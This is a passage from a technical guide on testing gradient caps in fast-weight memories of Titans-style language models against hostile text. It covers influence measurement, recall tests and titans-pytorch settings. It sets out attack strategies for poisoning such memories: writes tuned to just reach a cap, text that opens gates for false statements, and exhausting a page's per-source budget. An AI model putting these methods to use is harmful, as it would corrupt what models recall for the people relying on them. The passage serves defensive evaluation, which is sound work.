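5. Search for the most influential input, separately for one token, one chunk and a fixed budget of tokens.
6. Plot recall against the worst influence found.

### From recorded gradients to candidate caps

In ordinary training, people commonly clip gradients at a length of 1, a default that *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping* (2025) calls a heuristic. Gradient sizes vary widely between inner-loop designs, so there is little reason to copy that number into an inner loop. Feng and colleagues capped their chunk updates at 0.00001.

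Suppose that in one layer half the tokens have gradients shorter than 0.4, 99% shorter than 4, and 99.9% shorter than 12. Caps of 0.4, 4 and 12 would then cover a useful range. Each layer needs its own record of gradient lengths, and so does the start of a document, because a nearly empty memory makes large errors on almost everything.

A percentile shows how often a cap acts, but not how much useful information is lost. A cap at the 99th percentile shortens about 1,000 writes in a text of 100,000 tokens. If most of those writes are for new names and dates, the cap does much more harm than the 1% figure suggests. Marking the tokens that state facts in a few sample texts and checking where their gradients fall can help detect this problem.

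Spectral clipping is another form of cap. leloykun, who writes a blog on optimisers, defines it as keeping every singular value of a matrix between a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 0 and 1, the update from the earlier 16-token chunk would keep its 15 ordinary directions at strength 1, and the remaining one would fall from 100 to 1. Unlike Muon, clipping with these limits doesn't strengthen weak directions, so the update from a chunk of advertisements with a nearly closed gate stays weak.

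*Transformations*, part of the documentation for the optimiser library Optax, lists a clip that limits each update to a set fraction of the weights' size. This limit adapts to each layer, but it is a poor defence in an inner loop because every write that enlarges the memory also raises the limit. With a limit of 1% per write and no forgetting, 70 writes can double the memory's size, and 1,000 can make it about 21,000 times as large.

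### Training with the cap in place

Testing different caps on a model trained without them can exaggerate the loss of recall, because the slow weights have not adapted to the caps. It can also understate how much influence one input still has under a cap, because a model trained with that cap may learn to amplify what it reads from a weakly written memory.

Updating only the memory barely changed Di Nepi and colleagues' results. One explanation they offer is a mismatch of this kind, in which the frozen network computed keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. They also mention gating, capacity and interference, and their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

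A short second stage of training is an alternative to full training that takes less compute. *TNT* (2025) uses one to adapt a model to a new chunk length, to which memories with several layers are sensitive. It pretrains the model in a way that uses the hardware efficiently, then fine-tunes it for the small chunks it will use in operation. Fine-tuning with a cap might also work, though a developer should compare the result with at least one model trained with the cap from the start.

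After training, the developer should record the gradients again. The slow weights may now produce longer or shorter values, so a cap that began at the 99th percentile may act on almost every token or on none. A model with no cap and a smaller step size is also a useful control. If it matches the capped model on both recall and influence, the cap has no benefit over a smaller step.

### Testing recall

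The test facts should be invented, so that the model can't have learned them in training, and each question should come after the fact has left any attention window. Some facts should revise an earlier statement in the same text, because clipping weakens large corrections most. Some should be phrased like the text around them, because a passkey in unrelated text is unusually conspicuous. Comparing scores on the same questions with the fast weights on and off shows how much the memory contributes.

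Small tests can't distinguish between caps that are close in value. If two models each recall about 80% of the facts, each model must answer about 3,200 questions before a difference of two percentage points is twice its standard error. Fewer questions are usually enough if both models answer the same ones, but results also vary between training runs, so each cap needs to be tested with more than one seed.

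### Measuring influence by comparison

A tester can measure an input's influence by running the sequence twice, once with the input and once with neutral text of the same length in its place. The tester compares the fast weights and the memory's answers to a fixed set of queries between the two runs, then compares both again after many more tokens. Replacing the input is usually better than deleting it, because deletion shifts every later token and moves some of them into different chunks, which changes the memory for reasons unrelated to the input's content.

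Suppose a two-dimensional linear memory returns every query unchanged, so W is the identity matrix, and that β = 0.5. A hostile token has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0.6, 10.8). The memory returns (0.6, 0.8) for this key, so the error is (0, 10) and the gradient has length 10. Without a cap, the write adds (3, 4) to the second row of W; capping the gradient's length at 1 reduces this to (0.3, 0.4).

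Both runs then read two ordinary tokens, each with key (0, 1) and value (0, 1). The undisturbed memory already returns the right value and writes nothing. In the disturbed memory, each token halves the error at that key.

| Difference between the two runs | No cap | Cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, right after the hostile token | 5 | 0.5 |
| Answer to (1, 0), right after | 3 | 0.3 |
| Answer to (0, 1), right after | 4 | 0.4 |
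| Answer to (0.8, −0.6), right after | 0 | 0 |
| Fast weights, two tokens later | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Answer to (1, 0), two tokens later | 3 | 0.3 |
| Answer to (0, 1), two tokens later | 1 | 0.1 |
| Answer to (0.8, −0.6), two tokens later | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The later tokens repaired most of the damage at their own address, (0, 1), and none of it at (1, 0). They also created a difference at (0.8, −0.6). The two parts of the hostile write had cancelled there until the repair removed most of one part. A tester who queried only (0, 1) would conclude that the memory recovers quickly, and one who queried only (0.8, −0.6) right after the hostile token would find no influence.

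The cap's benefit also depends on how many hostile tokens the budget allows. Without the cap, one copy of the hostile token moves the memory by 5 and ten copies move it by just under 10. With the cap, one copy moves it by 0.5 and ten copies move it by 5. The cap therefore reduces the influence of one copy tenfold but the influence of ten copies by only about half, so step 5 measures the two cases separately.

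Real memories have far more dimensions, so an average over queries can hide a harmful write. In 128 dimensions, a write that shifts the answer at its own key by 0.5 typically shifts the answer to a random query of length 1 by about 0.04. The larger shift could make a false next word outrank the correct one if the correct one led by a narrow margin. The fixed queries should therefore include the input's own key and the keys of any facts worth protecting. The tester should report the largest shift as well as the average.

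Momentum affects when to measure a hostile token's influence, because the token keeps changing the memory after it has been processed, and its influence may peak several tokens later.

### What happens after the read

A cap limits the change to the memory, but a normalisation layer after the memory can enlarge it. Suppose the network rescales each answer to length 1. For the query (1, 0) in the example above, the capped write changes the answer from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3). After rescaling, the two answers differ by 0.29.

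If the hostile token produces the same error in a weaker memory, one that returns each query at a tenth of its length, the capped write changes the answer from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.3). After rescaling, the two answers differ by 1.17, compared with 1.39 without the cap. The cap therefore makes the write ten times smaller but reduces its influence on the next layer by only 16%.

Sun and colleagues normalise the memory's output and then add the input back, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. They made both changes for stability, and together these lowered perplexity from 15.27 to 14.05 in their ablation. Removing the normalisation only to make influence easier to bound might therefore reduce performance considerably.

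A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests tracking a change through later layers by giving each layer a sensitivity, a number that limits how much the output changes for a given small change in the input. Where these limits hold for every input, they multiply, so a shift of 0.5 that passes through three layers, each with a sensitivity of 2, becomes at most 4. Rescaling a vector to length 1 has no such fixed limit, because its sensitivity is 1 divided by the vector's original length and grows without limit as that length approaches zero. The multiplied bound is also usually far above the actual change in a deep network, so the tester still needs to compare the model's final answers in the two runs.

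### Searching for the worst input

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker when testing a limit, because its writes point in different directions and partly cancel, while an attacker can choose writes that all point the same way. Lei and colleagues' test of exact flow, which used corrupted digits, has this limitation.

The search also has to account for the cap. Against an uncapped memory, the best use of ten tokens may be one enormous error, and a search tuned to that case will make the cap look very effective. A search that accounts for the cap will spread the attack over ten writes that each just reach it. In models with gates, the search should also look for text that opens the gate for a false statement or erases old content, and for text that closes the gate before a true statement, which shows up only as lost recall.

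Clipping can also cause an automated search to miss attacks that still work. Once a component of the error is above its limit, making it slightly larger doesn't change the write, so the derivative that guides many automated searches is zero. The search stalls, and its estimate of the worst case is too low. Swapping words at random and keeping the most damaging version avoids this problem, though it is slower. Le Mercier and colleagues attacked Mamba with phrases written without any optimisation and with phrases optimised using access to the model's weights. A test of fast weights could reasonably include both kinds of attack.

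Each cap needs its own search with the same amount of computing, and the best attack on each model should also be tried on the others. Even then, the search may miss the worst input. For a linear memory with norm clipping, a single write can't exceed βc, so the true worst case for real text lies between the largest write found and βc.

The table uses invented figures to show what the final comparison might look like. The last column is the share of protected answers that the search could change with 1,000 tokens.

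| Cap | Facts recalled | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| 99.9th percentile | 90% | 45% |
| 99th percentile | 86% | 20% |
| 50th percentile | 52% | 17% |

With these results, the lowest cap would be hard to justify, since it gives up 34 points of recall for 3 points of protection. A cap at the 99.9th percentile loses almost no recall. Lowering it to the 99th is probably worthwhile for open web pages, but perhaps not for a company's own contracts.

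### Where the settings are in titans-pytorch

Many experiments with Titans use titans-pytorch, a public package described on its page as an unofficial implementation. One developer, not Google, chose its settings, and the package also includes designs that go beyond the original paper.

The memory class, `NeuralMemory`, takes the chunk length as `chunk_size`. The example on the page for version 0.5.3 sets it to 64, which divides a sequence of 1,024 positions into 16 chunks. This value is neither a recommendation nor the default. According to a comment there, smaller chunks perform better on shorter sequences but use more computer memory. The full Transformer in the same package also has a `segment_len` setting, which controls the length of its attention window and is separate from the number of tokens that share a write.

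Three other settings affect how much one input can change the memory: the function that turns a token's score into a step size, the spectral normalisation of surprises, and the cap on the length of inner gradients. Their names and defaults can change between releases, so testers should check them in the source of the installed version and record them with the results.

The source code also shows details that a setting's name leaves out. A gradient cap may apply to each token or to a whole chunk, to each weight matrix or to all of them together, and before or after the step size and momentum. If it applies before momentum, one gradient can still contribute more than the cap in total across updates. Spectral normalisation, if it works as Muon does, strengthens weak updates, so it can't replace clipping. A direct check is to log the length of the update as it enters the memory while feeding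 in larger and larger errors, and see whether the length stops growing.

### A cap per token, per chunk or per source

Per-token and per-chunk caps start over with each new token or chunk, so they don't limit the total change an author can make with enough text. A cap per source would limit the total change from each web page, user or file. Suppose the limits are 0.1 per token, 1 per chunk of 1,024 tokens and 5 per source, with each limit applied alone and no forgetting in the memory. The table shows the most that 10,240 hostile tokens could change the memory under each limit.

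| Limit | All on one page | Spread over ten sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per token | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 per chunk | 10 | 10 |
| 5 per source | 5 | 50 |

Only the source budget runs out permanently. This stops a single long page from accumulating thousands of small writes, but an attacker who controls many sites gets a new budget with each one. Someone who can add a comment near the top of an honest page could also use up that page's budget and keep the true statements below it out of the memory. The chunk cap has a milder version of this weakness, because a passage that produces large writes can use most of its chunk's allowance and leave little for the other text there.

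The operator must also choose how to count writes against the budget. Adding up their lengths penalises long, harmless documents, because 100,000 writes of size 0.001 use up 100. The operator can instead add up the writes themselves and limit the length of the sum. If the harmless writes are at right angles to each other, their sum has a length of only about 0.32, while the same number of equally large writes in one direction still reaches 100. This method separates a steady push from ordinary reading, but it requires storing a matrix as large as the fast weights for every source, and an attacker could still plant many weak associations in different directions.

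A source budget also requires labels that the author of the text can't forge. The program that fetches a page can attach the label, but a heading inside the page won't work, because anyone who writes the page can write the heading. When one chunk contains text from several sources, the model has to limit each source's contribution before adding the contributions together, because it can't separate them afterwards.
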